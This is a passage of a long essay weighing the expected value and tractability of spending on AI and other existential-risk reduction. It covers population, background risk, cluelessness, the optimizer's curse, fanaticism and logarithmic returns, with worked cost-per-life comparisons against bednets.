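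A defender also doesn't have to believe that the time of perils hypothesis is probably true. Suppose someone gives it a 10% chance, with two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. Their expected value for the 10% cut is about 16v, compared with 0.1v under constant risk. The scenario would contribute less than 0.1v only if their credence in it were below about 0.06%, and a lack of good arguments for the time of perils hardly justifies that much confidence against it. The weakness of this reply is that nearly all the value comes from one unlikely scenario, and nobody has much evidence about its probability. Even if such a future is fairly likely, it could also be very hard to make more likely.

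### Three corrections to earlier estimates

Earlier estimates of the value of reducing risk are often much higher than these models imply. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) identifies three reasons for the difference and shows how much each matters.

**Cumulative risk.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. That is correct if the cut applies to the risk over the whole billion years, but people today mainly affect the risk in their own century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving all ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk to about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad prints 1.6). That is roughly 100,000 times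 lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists believe it to be, so this tiny cut in cumulative risk would require huge cuts in the risk in every century.

However, a small chance of surviving a billion years does not by itself make the expected future small. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a direct reply, restates the problem with a risk of 0.001% per thousand years. At that risk, humanity has only about a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years, but it lasts 100 million years on average. The expected future is small only if the risk per century stays high.

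**Background risk.** Removing one danger is worth less if others remain. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%, the same price and effect that Greaves and MacAskill assume for pandemics. On one of their three estimates of the risk, this would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If humanity faces a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises about 400-fold, to $7,100 to $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises another fivefold, to $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. Even on the highest estimate of biological risk, which originally gave a cost of $5 or less, the corrected cost is $250 to $1,000.

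These results assume a pessimistic view of risk. If the total risk is instead 1% per century, the cost estimate that began at $18 to $50 for the same programme becomes $1,800 to $5,000. That is still well above the benchmark, but it is one-twentieth of the cost at 20% risk.

**Population.** Many estimates of future lives are based on how many people a region could support, whereas demographers project how many will be born. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from over five in 1965, and the average in many countries is well below the roughly two needed to keep a population stable. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears extended these trends and found that if births settle at 1.66 per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even without a catastrophe. MacAskill's scenario of a long future on Earth has 50 million billion people, about two million times as many. If the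 projection is right, Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, 10¹⁴, is 3,000 to 5,000 times too high.

Fertility could recover if groups with large families grow or technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad replies that births are falling in high-fertility groups too, and that washing machines and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline. But the projection still assumes that present trends will continue for centuries. It also strengthens the case for raising birth rates. If extinction would prevent only 30 billion lives, raising birth rates might add far more people than preventing extinction would save.

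Assumptions about population growth matter even in a very optimistic case. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that begins settling the stars within a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, reducing extinction risk is worth more than a standard health programme if later risk is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad slows the expansion by letting each colony grow for a thousand years before it sends people onwards, which lowers the threshold to about 0.145%.

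### A wider range of futures

Thorstad's formulas use whole centuries and mostly assume that protection lasts either one century or forever. The research organisation Rethink Priorities built a more flexible model, which Muñoz Morán presents with code in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. The model works in years and lets users choose how risk changes, how the value of each year grows, and how long an action's effect lasts.

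In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and humanity faces a 20% risk over the next hundred years and about 1% per century after that. Halving the annual risk for five years increases the expected future from 5,116.5 years to 5,145.2, so it is worth about 28.6 years of a world like ours. Halving a risk is an extreme achievement, so Muñoz Morán gives most results for cutting it by one part in 10,000.

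If that small cut lasts five years, and both risk and yearly value stay constant, it is worth 0.0005 years of the world's life, or a little over four hours. If we instead assume a time of perils, it is worth about three days. If value also grows cubically, it is worth about 54,600 years. The largest of these estimates is about 100 million times the smallest, for the same action.

Even four hours is not negligible across eight billion people. Muñoz Morán values a year of the present world at about 0.85 healthy years per person, so the least favourable of these cases still gives 3.4 million healthy years. At Thorstad's benchmark of $100 per healthy year, the reduction in risk would be worth spending up to $340 million on. The model does not address whether anyone could achieve it for that amount.

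Muñoz Morán also considers a series of dangerous periods, which he calls great filters. AI might be one of them, with another arriving after some calm centuries. In his table, a second filter lowers the value of acting now by only about a fifth. Someone can therefore expect danger to return and still defend work on AI, as long as it does not return too often.

The longer a reduction in risk lasts, the more it is worth, but with diminishing returns. If risk and value stay constant over time, protection for 50 years is worth almost ten times as much as protection for five, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 makes it worth only about 50% more. Muñoz Morán suspects that large effects rarely last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have taken the same step a little later.

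### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Thorstad and Muñoz Morán both model extinction, after which nothing further has value. Some AI catastrophes don't fit these models, because a large population of people or machines would remain. Thorstad says readers may take his three corrections to apply only to extinction. He expects that counting other catastrophes would not rescue the case for reducing existential risk, but gives no model to show this.

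A simple extension suggests that it could. Suppose the 20% risk this century is of permanent dictatorship supported by AI, and that each century under it is as bad as a normal century is good. If the regime has only a 0.1% chance of ending each century, it lasts a thousand centuries on average. Cutting the risk by 10% lowers the chance of dictatorship by two percentage points, which avoids 20 bad centuries in expectation. This is worth far more than the 0.1v from Thorstad's simplest model, even if free societies would still face a 20% risk each century. But the result depends on the regime being much more stable than free societies. If it were just as fragile, the value would be only about 0.2v.

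Digital minds complicate the population argument too. Falling birth rates are weak evidence about software that can copy itself, and Thorstad accepts that machines built to value expansion might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. Anyone who counts machine lives equally with human ones could again assume a huge future population, but the safety and welfare of those machines might then matter more than human survival. Thorstad leaves readers to decide what to make of this possibility.

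### What changes for spending on AI

Thorstad's results lower the estimated value of success, but they do not show that success is unlikely. Every formula takes the fraction f as an input, and the models do not include how much money it would take to achieve it. He accepts that some efforts may cost so little that their benefits to people alive today justify them.

We can apply his simplest model to Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion would avert 1% of AI catastrophes. Suppose that total risk is 20% per century, that AI accounts for half of it, in line with Ord's estimate of 10%, and that each century contains 10 billion lives. The money then removes 0.5% of the total risk, which is worth 0.005v, or 50 million lives. That is $20 per life, compared with $4,000 for bednets. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the cost is $125 per life. Including future generations therefore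 makes the benefit about six times larger in this model, but would make it 12,500 times larger if there were 10¹⁴ future people.

The result is very different for someone who thinks AI is a small part of a large total risk. If AI adds only the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume, and the total is still 20%, saving a life costs $2,000. On Geruso and Spears's population projection, without any background risk, the same 0.1% gives a cost of $3,300 to $5,000 per life, about the same as bednets. So a high estimate of the risk from other sources is a reason to give AI less priority.

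In the case where AI makes up half the risk, AI work would be as cost-effective as bednets if $1 billion averted 0.005% of AI catastrophes instead of 1%. A sceptic who thinks the 1% figure is more than 200 times too high can now reject the spending without a special view of tiny probabilities or future people. The figure may also depend on the level of risk. Thorstad notes that reducing risk further may be harder when background risk is lower. If so, $1 billion might remove a larger fraction of a high risk than of a low one, and risk reduction would be worth more under pessimistic assumptions than his formulas imply.

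The comparison between AI and pandemics hardly changes, because under constant risk a shorter future shrinks the value of both by the same proportion.

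## Whether anyone can tell which actions help

Greaves and MacAskill disagree with Thorstad about how much reducing risk is worth, but both sides assume in their calculations that the work does reduce it. Some of the people most worried about AI doubt this, because they suspect that safety-minded researchers and companies have made advanced AI arrive sooner, leaving the world less time to prepare.

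Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they prefer, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published an influential version in 2017, partly to give machines goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-3. Human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used the same method. Within three months, Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and Google had announced a rival chatbot.

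Critics conclude that a safety technique turned a research curiosity into a product and started a race. Christiano replied in early 2023 that the method had little effect on the pace of progress. He argued that training on examples written by people works nearly as well, so a usable chatbot would have appeared soon anyway. He also expected any delay would have led to faster, more abrupt progress later.

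The argument about companies is similar. Worry about AI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a more safety-focused developer. Both went on to build some of the world's most capable AI systems. In Anthropic's defence, it had a version of its Claude chatbot in 2022 but did not release it until after ChatGPT came out. Its supporters add that safety researchers need access to leading systems, and that others would have built them anyway.

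Judging whether this work did more good than harm requires knowing how many months sooner it made advanced AI arrive, how much danger each lost month adds, and how much safer the methods made the systems. Four objections to putting AI first start from doubts like these.

### Effects that fade with distance

Even an action that clearly helps today may not matter in a thousand years. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and that there is almost no record of anyone predicting the effects of their actions over centuries. He asks how quickly an action's influence would have to fade for work on the far future to do less good than ordinary health programmes.

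He compares two ways to spend $1 million. A health programme yields 10,000 years of healthy life by saving about 333 people, who each gain 30 years. The other option, such as research on pandemics, slightly raises the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years. To estimate this increase, he assumes that humanity would raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if it spent all its working time on the problem for a thousand years. One million dollars buys two trillionths of that time, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. He intends this figure to be a large underestimate.

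The gain lasts until something cancels it. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, so that there would have been a civilisation anyway. Tarsney calls both kinds of event exogenous nullifying events. If they happen at a rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the spending is therefore:

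p × the sum, over all future years t, of (value of civilisation in year t) × e^(−rt)

Here p is the initial change in probability, and t counts from a thousand years ahead. If people stay on Earth and each year is worth 6 billion healthy years, about as much as today, the sum is close to 6 billion ÷ r. If they settle the stars, the value grows cubically, and Tarsney assumes 300 million people per star. This table gives the value of the $1 million as a multiple of the health programme's:

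| Nullifying events per year | People settle the stars | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

The long-term option is better if the rate is below about 1 in 7,400 per year with space settlement, or about 1 in 80 million per year without it. Thorstad lowered the first threshold by assuming slower expansion. Tarsney finds the second extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves may by itself be higher than that.

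These results depend heavily on p. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about AI, scaled down to $1 million, implies that the money reduces risk by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. If p is that high and people remain confined to Earth, the break-even rate rises to 0.6% per year, provided the gain survives the first thousand years. Tarsney considers a rate below that level entirely realistic. This objection therefore has little force for anyone who accepts the usual estimates for AI, and the remaining dispute is over whether those estimates are credible.

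The model does help identify which kinds of AI work are most likely to have only temporary effects, since an effect lasts only if the world would not have reached the same state without it. Tarsney suspects that reforms of institutions and values are easier to undo, or to achieve later, than the prevention of extinction. A company's promise to test its systems, for example, may lapse within a few years. If Christiano is right that others would soon have found a substitute for human feedback, both the benefit and the harm of inventing human feedback early were short-lived, unless advanced AI arrives in the interval. Tarsney's target is also only that an intelligent civilisation exists, which might be met by a machine civilisation that had replaced humanity. Applying the model to AI takeover therefore requires redefining the target as a civilisation worth having.

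### When an action is neither better nor worse

Cluelessness means being unable to say, even in expectation, whether an action makes the far future better or worse. Even a trip to the shops raises a mild form of the problem, because it has unforeseeable effects on who is born later, though these plausibly cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI safety is different, because its supporters expect it to help through its intended effect. They think it is too pessimistic to insist that such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

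But the dispute over human feedback doesn't fit the case of the shopping trip either, because there are specific reasons to think the method helped, specific reasons to think it did harm, and no rule for weighing them. Some philosophers respond that a person in this position should have a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence, rather than a single one. On this view, the person should call one option better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set.

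Suppose a donor is considering a grant to improve a safety method. All her advisers agree that the method itself would cut the risk of catastrophe by one in a million. One thinks the grant would not affect the pace of AI, so the risk would fall by that full amount. Another thinks the grant would bring advanced AI forward by a day and that losing that day would add three in a million to the risk, for a net increase of two in a million. If the evidence rules out neither view, the grant is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

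The two options are not equal either. If they were, adding any small bonus to one would make it the better choice. But suppose someone offers to save five more lives for certain if the donor makes the grant. One adviser still thinks the grant and the bonus together are good, and the other still thinks they are harmful. The donor may therefore choose either option, and the theory doesn't help her decide.

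Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which AI work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. They admit that this is less clear than the same claim about a single best estimate, and they list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case. Their reply also mainly addresses the possibility that the benefit is very small, whereas the second adviser thinks the effect is negative. Ruling out her view requires evidence about acceleration, which the size of the future doesn't provide.

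A person may also prefer bednets because the odds are better known. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Greaves and MacAskill answer that an altruist should care how uncertain the outcome for the world is, rather than how uncertain her own contribution is. If you already stand to win $100 when a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, adding a $100 bet on black for the same draw guarantees you $100, even though the odds of the second bet alone are unknown. Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that work on existential risk makes the world's prospects more uncertain overall. They also consider aversion to unknown odds irrational, which other philosophers dispute.

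A deeper worry is that there may be considerations nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. These people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would have missed the value of bringing forward the scientific revolution. Anyone trying to steer AI today may be making an equally large mistake.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that we are unaware of much that matters but think we can still use ordinary expected value. Every model leaves out detail, and a choice can be reasonable given what one knows even if more knowledge would change it. A model can also include a catch-all for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". Any better projects that nobody has thought of would only raise the amount of good that society could do for the far future.

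Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, challenged this approach in a series of essays on unawareness in 2025. The approach needs an expected value for the catch-all under each option. He sees no good basis for giving these values precise numbers or for assuming that they cancel, since being ignorant of them is different from knowing that they are equal. If the range for the catch-all is wide, it can outweigh every known benefit, and even a careful analysis of everything else can't settle whether AI work is better than doing nothing. He concludes that impartial concern for all consequences may give no guidance on such choices.

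The main question is whether a judgement that an action helps or harms can be any better than a guess when it leaves out most of the relevant considerations. Greaves and MacAskill think that aiming at safety makes safety somewhat more likely. That was a reasonable argument for work on human feedback in 2017, but informed people still disagree about whether that work helped.

### The winner is usually overrated

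Someone who accepts ordinary probabilities still has to choose among estimates that contain errors. Donors pick the option with the highest estimate, and an option is more likely to rank first if somebody has overestimated it. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased but has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option will, on average, get 0.85 less than estimated.

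This does not by itself make the choice wrong. A statistician's post with the same title, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that the mistake is to expect too much of the winner. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the highest is still the best choice, but if some are much noisier than others, the ranking can be wrong.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by moving it towards a prior, which is the value one would have expected before doing the analysis. The weight on the estimate is 1 ÷ (1 + (E/S)²), where E is the typical size of the error and S is how much the true values vary between projects. The rest of the weight goes to the prior.

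A hypothetical donor is choosing between two grants of $100,000. The first would buy bednets and save an estimated 25 lives, at $4,000 per life, and good trials keep the typical error down to 5 lives. The second would fund an AI project estimated to save 100 lives, with a typical error of 100. The donor's prior is that a project saves 5 lives, and she thinks the true number typically differs from that by 20.

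| | Bednets | AI project | AI project, if true values vary by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated lives saved | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Typical error | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight on the estimate | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Lives saved after correction | 24 | 9 | 53 |

The AI project looks four times as good as bednets before the correction and less than half as good afterwards. In the last column it looks better than bednets again, because a high estimate is more likely to reflect a high value if AI projects vary enormously in value. The two grants tie in this example when the true values of AI projects vary by about 50 lives. Trials can help to answer such questions for bednets, but for AI, the donor has to guess how much the true values vary, and the comparison depends on that guess.

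titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applies the curse to the danger itself. The pseudonymous blogger simulates a researcher who examines 100 threats, most of them very improbable, and who is typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. The threat that comes top appears to have about a 1% chance of ending humanity, but the median overestimate is more than 50,000-fold. With 10 threats instead of 100, it is about 1,000-fold.

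In another run, half the threats are speculative, and the other half are better understood, so their estimates have errors of only a factor of ten. The leading speculative threat appears 175 times as dangerous as the leading well-understood one but is actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, but titotal argues that someone who considers the AI estimate much less certain could reasonably rank nuclear war higher.

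These results depend on how the simulation creates its threats. In the discussion under titotal's post, dan.pandori objected that the true dangers are too close together and the errors too large, so error is guaranteed to decide the ranking. Smith and Winkler (2007) likewise say in a correction to their paper that disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. titotal answered with a run in which the true dangers differ by seven orders of magnitude and the errors are smaller, and the median overestimate was still over 100-fold.

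A donor who maximises expected value also needs the average probability rather than the median. If a threat has a 99% chance of being a one-in-a-million danger and a 1% chance of being a one-in-a-hundred one, its median is one in a million but its average is about one in 10,000. titotal does not report averages, but the default settings imply them. Under those settings, a threat estimated at 1% has a median true probability of about one in 3 million and an average of about one in 85,000. That average is 85 times lower than the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume for AI. On their other assumptions, with 10¹⁴ future people, AI work would still save about 1.2 lives per $100, nearly 50 times as many as bednets.

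So even a large correction to the risk estimate doesn't reverse that comparison. But the estimate that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes also needs correcting, and it has less evidence behind it than the risk estimate does. Choosing the projects with the highest estimated benefit can also favor those whose harms were overlooked. Someone ranking safety projects in 2017 might have put human feedback near the top partly because they hadn't counted the harm from speeding up AI development.

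Another commenter, Jack_S, rejects the idea that AI was singled out from other threats by chance. Several people identified the danger independently, often long before anyone ranked it, and the behaviour of recent systems has since added evidence. But titotal thinks the communities that study these risks are too closely connected for their agreement to be strong evidence. Jack_S also notes that high uncertainty can be a reason to do more research on a cause. That supports funding research into how dangerous AI is, though not necessarily funding a particular remedy.

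### Tiny chances of vast value

The last objection accepts the probabilities and the high expected value, but denies that people must act on them. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always favours such gambles when the prize is large enough.

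Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. Most people would give up the certainty of saving the 1,000 lives for a 99% chance of saving far more. If they kept accepting such trades, each lowering the chance of success by 1% of its current value in exchange for far more lives, the chance would be one in a trillion after about 2,750 trades. Anyone who refuses the final gamble but ranks options consistently must have refused one of the trades, and so must hold that at some point no number of lives, however large, can make up for a 1% lower chance. Greaves and MacAskill take this argument from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, and think it suggests that avoiding fanaticism may require giving up too much. They still regard the objection as one of the most plausible ways for their case to fail.

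They also doubt that the charge of fanaticism applies to society. On their figures, spending $1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, a trip with a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls that fanatical. So a government or large foundation seems to be dealing with probabilities that people already take seriously.

If the effect is proportional, a person who gives $10,000 changes the odds by one in 10 billion. Greaves and MacAskill give a price of $10 billion for this result, but it follows from their usual figure of $1 billion. Their nearest everyday comparison is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, though they concede that people may buckle up for other reasons. Donors can be fairly confident that the same $10,000 spent on bednets would save two or three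 lives.

Yet it would be odd if the answer depended on who holds the money. Suppose 100,000 people have $10,000 each. If each ignores the chance because it is too small, nobody spends the $1 billion, even though they would all vote for a government to spend it. People face the same problem when deciding whether to vote in a national election, and many treat their vote as a share in what the group achieves. That reasoning is most convincing when the group is large enough to matter and its members work toward the same goal, and less so if some of the money speeds AI up while the rest is spent on making it safe.

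The correction for noisy estimates also weakens the distinction between society and the single donor. If the risk from AI is one in 85,000 instead of 0.1%, spending $1 billion to avert 1% of catastrophes lowers the risk by only about one in 8 million. That is well below the cyclist's risk, so even a government would be acting on a very small chance. But for someone who thinks the risk is 10%, the same spending would lower it by one in 1,000.

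Tarsney roughly measures how much a choice depends on extreme cases by calculating how much probability must be removed from the best and worst outcomes before the other option wins. For work on existential risk, he finds that this could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less, or as much as 10⁻⁸, depending on one's other beliefs. In his model, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that civilisation then becomes very stable, makes the long-term option 47 times as valuable as the health programme. Nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a million, before counting the one-in-50-trillion chance that the money makes any difference.

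Tarsney has also developed a theory under which people may sometimes ignore small chances. They are less free to do so when they are very uncertain about how much value there is in the rest of the world. He thinks that, under this theory, donors are probably still required to prefer existential risk work when it has the higher expected value, but he calls such cases borderline.

### Is AI hit harder than other causes?

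Fading influence is a problem for every attempt to help the far future. It is a reason to prevent permanent losses rather than reform things that later generations can change back, and AI work includes both. The fanaticism objection, which is about acting on tiny probabilities, counts less against work on AI than against work on most other existential risks because the estimates of AI's danger are higher, so a donor who ignores tiny probabilities should drop asteroid detection long before AI safety.

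The optimiser's curse counts more heavily against AI because the evidence there is weakest. A sceptical prior would considerably shrink AI's lead over pandemic work in Greaves and MacAskill's figures. But the figures for extinction from engineered pandemics are also guesses, and should shrink too.

Cluelessness is hard to confine to AI safety. Bednets change how many people live and how fast economies grow, which may affect the pace of technology, including AI. Greaves and MacAskill leave such long-run effects out of their benchmark. If a donor must count every consequence, unknown effects threaten the case for bednets as much as the case for AI safety. To prefer bednets because of cluelessness, she needs a further principle, such as acting only on effects she can foresee.

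AI work does have an unusual foreseeable risk, though, because it can speed up AI development. Making AI systems more reliable also makes them more useful, and so more profitable to build, whereas distributing masks doesn't make viruses more infectious. Some pandemic research has a similar problem, since a study of how a virus spreads can help an attacker. The risk also varies within AI work. Work that improves a company's product carries the full risk of acceleration. Tests for dangerous behaviour in finished systems seem to carry less, although a reassuring result may also persuade a company to release a system sooner.

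## Estimating what extra money buys without a track record

A donor who is convinced that AI safety work does more good than harm still has to estimate how much good the next dollar does. In an older field, past results can help. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who gave the formula for good per dollar its quantitative form, uses the example of medical research. If its funding grows by 3% a year, healthy life expectancy rises by about six months every decade, and research produces all of that gain, then each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. A doubling takes about 23 such increases, so it would add about 14 months. Nobody can do this calculation for AI safety, because nobody knows how much of the danger past work has removed. People who estimate its tractability start instead from their uncertainty about how hard the problem is.

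### Spreading belief over orders of magnitude

In a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt defines a problem's difficulty as the total resources needed to solve it. He assumes that a problem stays entirely unsolved until total spending reaches that level, and is then solved completely. Real progress is less abrupt, but he doubts that the simplification changes the results much. The method is meant for one-off problems, such as proving a conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor, where even an informed guess about the cost could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. It isn't needed for a task such as giving every child a laptop, where the cost can be estimated by multiplying the price of a laptop by the number of children.

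His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range of costs, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, deserves more than 30% of our belief. The simplest way to express it is to choose a lowest plausible cost, x, and a highest, y, and treat every order of magnitude between them as equally likely. Raising total spending from R to R + d then adds this much to the chance of success, where ln is the natural logarithm:

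ln((R + d)/R) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose that making advanced AI safe would cost somewhere between $100 million and $100 trillion (close to a year of the world's economic output), and that each doubling of spending within this range is equally likely to be the one that reaches the required amount. The top of the range is a million times the bottom, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion raises the chance of success by ln(2)/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.69/13.8, which is 5 percentage points. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion adds the same 5 points but costs ten times as much. Returns are therefore logarithmic, and the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

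The ends of the range are guesses, but changing them makes little difference. If the highest plausible cost were $10 trillion, the same step would add 6%. If it were a thousand times $100 trillion, the step would add 3.3%.

The failure to find a solution so far also suggests a higher cost. If people would have recognised a solution, and $1 billion has not produced one, then the true cost must be above $1 billion. That leaves five orders of magnitude of possible costs, so the next doubling of spending has a 6% chance of success. This update is less convincing for alignment than for fusion, because a method that works on current AI systems may fail on more capable ones, so people might not recognise a solution if they had it.

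The assumption of even belief fails when we know something about what solving the problem requires. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would still have had almost no chance of protecting the world, because making and delivering billions of doses costs far more. AI safety may have a minimum cost too, since a new technique protects nobody until developers adopt it, and a treaty needs inspectors.

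### From one problem to a whole field

AI safety might depend on one decisive discovery, or it might be a collection of problems that people can solve separately, such as detecting when a system lies, guarding systems against theft and writing workable laws. Cotton-Barratt argues that spending on a collection also gives roughly logarithmic returns if the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable to solve, and no single solution is worth far more than the rest. If a field has as many problems that cost around $10 million to solve as problems that cost around $1 million, solving all the $10 million problems does about as much good as solving all the $1 million ones but costs ten times as much.

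This result doesn't require researchers to choose their problems well. In one of his spreadsheets, 100 equally valuable problems each take 5% more work than the one before, and researchers who cannot tell them apart work on all of them at once. An extra unit of work is then about one-quarter as valuable after 1,000 units as after 200, compared with one-fifth under logarithmic returns.

Some of the history of science fits the logarithmic pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially. US approvals of new drugs look similar, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that the drug figures may have other causes. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the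 square root of the total in young ones, which means returns declined more slowly there. AI safety is a young field, so the logarithmic rule may somewhat underestimate its returns.

### Why tractability rarely differs more than a hundredfold

Logarithmic returns limit how much problems can differ in tractability. Suppose that each doubling of resources gives a 10% chance of solving a typical problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling gives only a 1% chance, so a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, gives only 10%. Few solvable problems look that hard. Even for founding a settlement on Mars, a thousandfold increase in funding would probably give a better chance than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare because somebody has usually solved them already. Most problems that donors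 seriously consider should therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling.

Causes can differ in scale by much more than that. Greaves and MacAskill's figures make AI millions of times as likely as a large asteroid to cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and a general sense that AI is a hard problem isn't enough to offset that gap. But they put the risk from AI at only 22 times the risk from pandemics. If both causes received the same money, a difference in tractability well within the hundredfold range could put pandemics ahead.

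The argument has exceptions. Teleportation may be impossible, and no physicist would know where to start. Some tasks, such as paying people to haul away a heap of rubbish, have no diminishing returns, so doubling a tiny budget achieves very little. Attempts to shift human culture for thousands of years may differ in their chances of success by a factor of a million, because we have so little evidence about what would work. A field can also be neglected because the people who looked at it found nothing useful to do.

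Alignment could be an exception of this kind if nobody has a workable plan. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety projects in a report commissioned by Rethink Priorities, thinks people understand alignment well enough to be fairly confident that they are nowhere close to solving it. Even if he is right, the cost could be high but still within the ordinary range, because a field that is nowhere close to a solution after spending $1 billion may be close after spending $100 billion.

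### If alignment is either easy or impossible

Some sceptics reject the even spread of belief. They think alignment is probably either so easy that developers will manage it without extra funding or so hard that no amount of money will help.

Suppose a sceptic gives each of these possibilities 45% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly from $100 million to $100 trillion. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion then adds a tenth of 5%, or 0.5%, which is still half the effect that Greaves and MacAskill assume for $1 billion. To get down to 0.005%, the sceptic would have to assign only 0.1% to that range, and so be 99.9% sure that money makes no difference.

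Such confidence is hard to justify when, according to Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, assessments of the problem's tractability "vary enormously". But disagreement among experts does not by itself favour the middle of the range. If half of them think alignment is easy and half think it is impossible, a person who trusts them all equally ends up close to the sceptic's position.

The objection also applies more to technical alignment than to other AI work. If alignment is impossible, a law that stops companies from building the most dangerous systems becomes more valuable. If alignment is easy, a dictator could still use an obedient system to seize power, so work to prevent that would still matter. A sceptic about alignment therefore needs separate reasons to think that money spent on policy achieves nothing.

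### Deadlines and work that takes time

The formula includes how much money is spent but not when. AI safety work has to succeed before somebody builds a system that could cause a catastrophe, so the relevant total is what people will have spent by then. As Cotton-Barratt points out in the essay on medical research, work that nobody does now is often done later, so a donor should ask how much further along the field will be at each future date because of her money.

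Suppose the total so far is $1 billion, but other funders will raise it to $10 billion before the deadline. An extra $1 billion then raises the final total from $10 billion to $11 billion and adds about 0.7% instead of 5%. If others will spend $100 billion, it adds only 0.07%. If only the total amount of money matters, a nearer deadline makes each extra dollar more valuable, because other funders will add less before it arrives.

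But money can't always replace time. Robert Wiblin, in an early guide to the cause for 80,000 Hours, suggested that the solution might need several insights in sequence. If it takes five steps, each lasting at least two years whatever the budget, it will take at least ten years. A donor who thinks dangerous AI has a 60% chance of arriving sooner than that should multiply the expected effect of funding this research by 0.4. Early money can also be worth more than the same amount later, because a large budget in the final year can't make up for earlier steps that were never taken. Wiblin also hoped that researchers who had completed several steps in advance could finish the rest quickly once they knew what advanced AI looked like.

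Dickens thinks this problem affects much of the field. He writes that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is over 15 years away, while forecasts give a 25% to 75% chance that it arrives within five to ten years. He would move money towards briefing policymakers and drafting laws. He concedes that policy work also has slow stages, since ideally experts would spend 10 to 20 years developing a consensus before anyone campaigned for it.

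The table shows how these doubts combine. It assumes that only the 8 billion people alive today count, that the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 1%, and that a solution would remove all of that risk. For comparison, bednets save a life for $4,000.

| Assumptions about an extra $1 billion | Share of catastrophes averted | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Even belief over the whole range; others spend $1 billion in total | 5% | $250 |
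| Even belief; others spend $10 billion before the deadline | 0.7% | $1,800 |
| 10% of belief in the range; others spend $1 billion | 0.5% | $2,500 |
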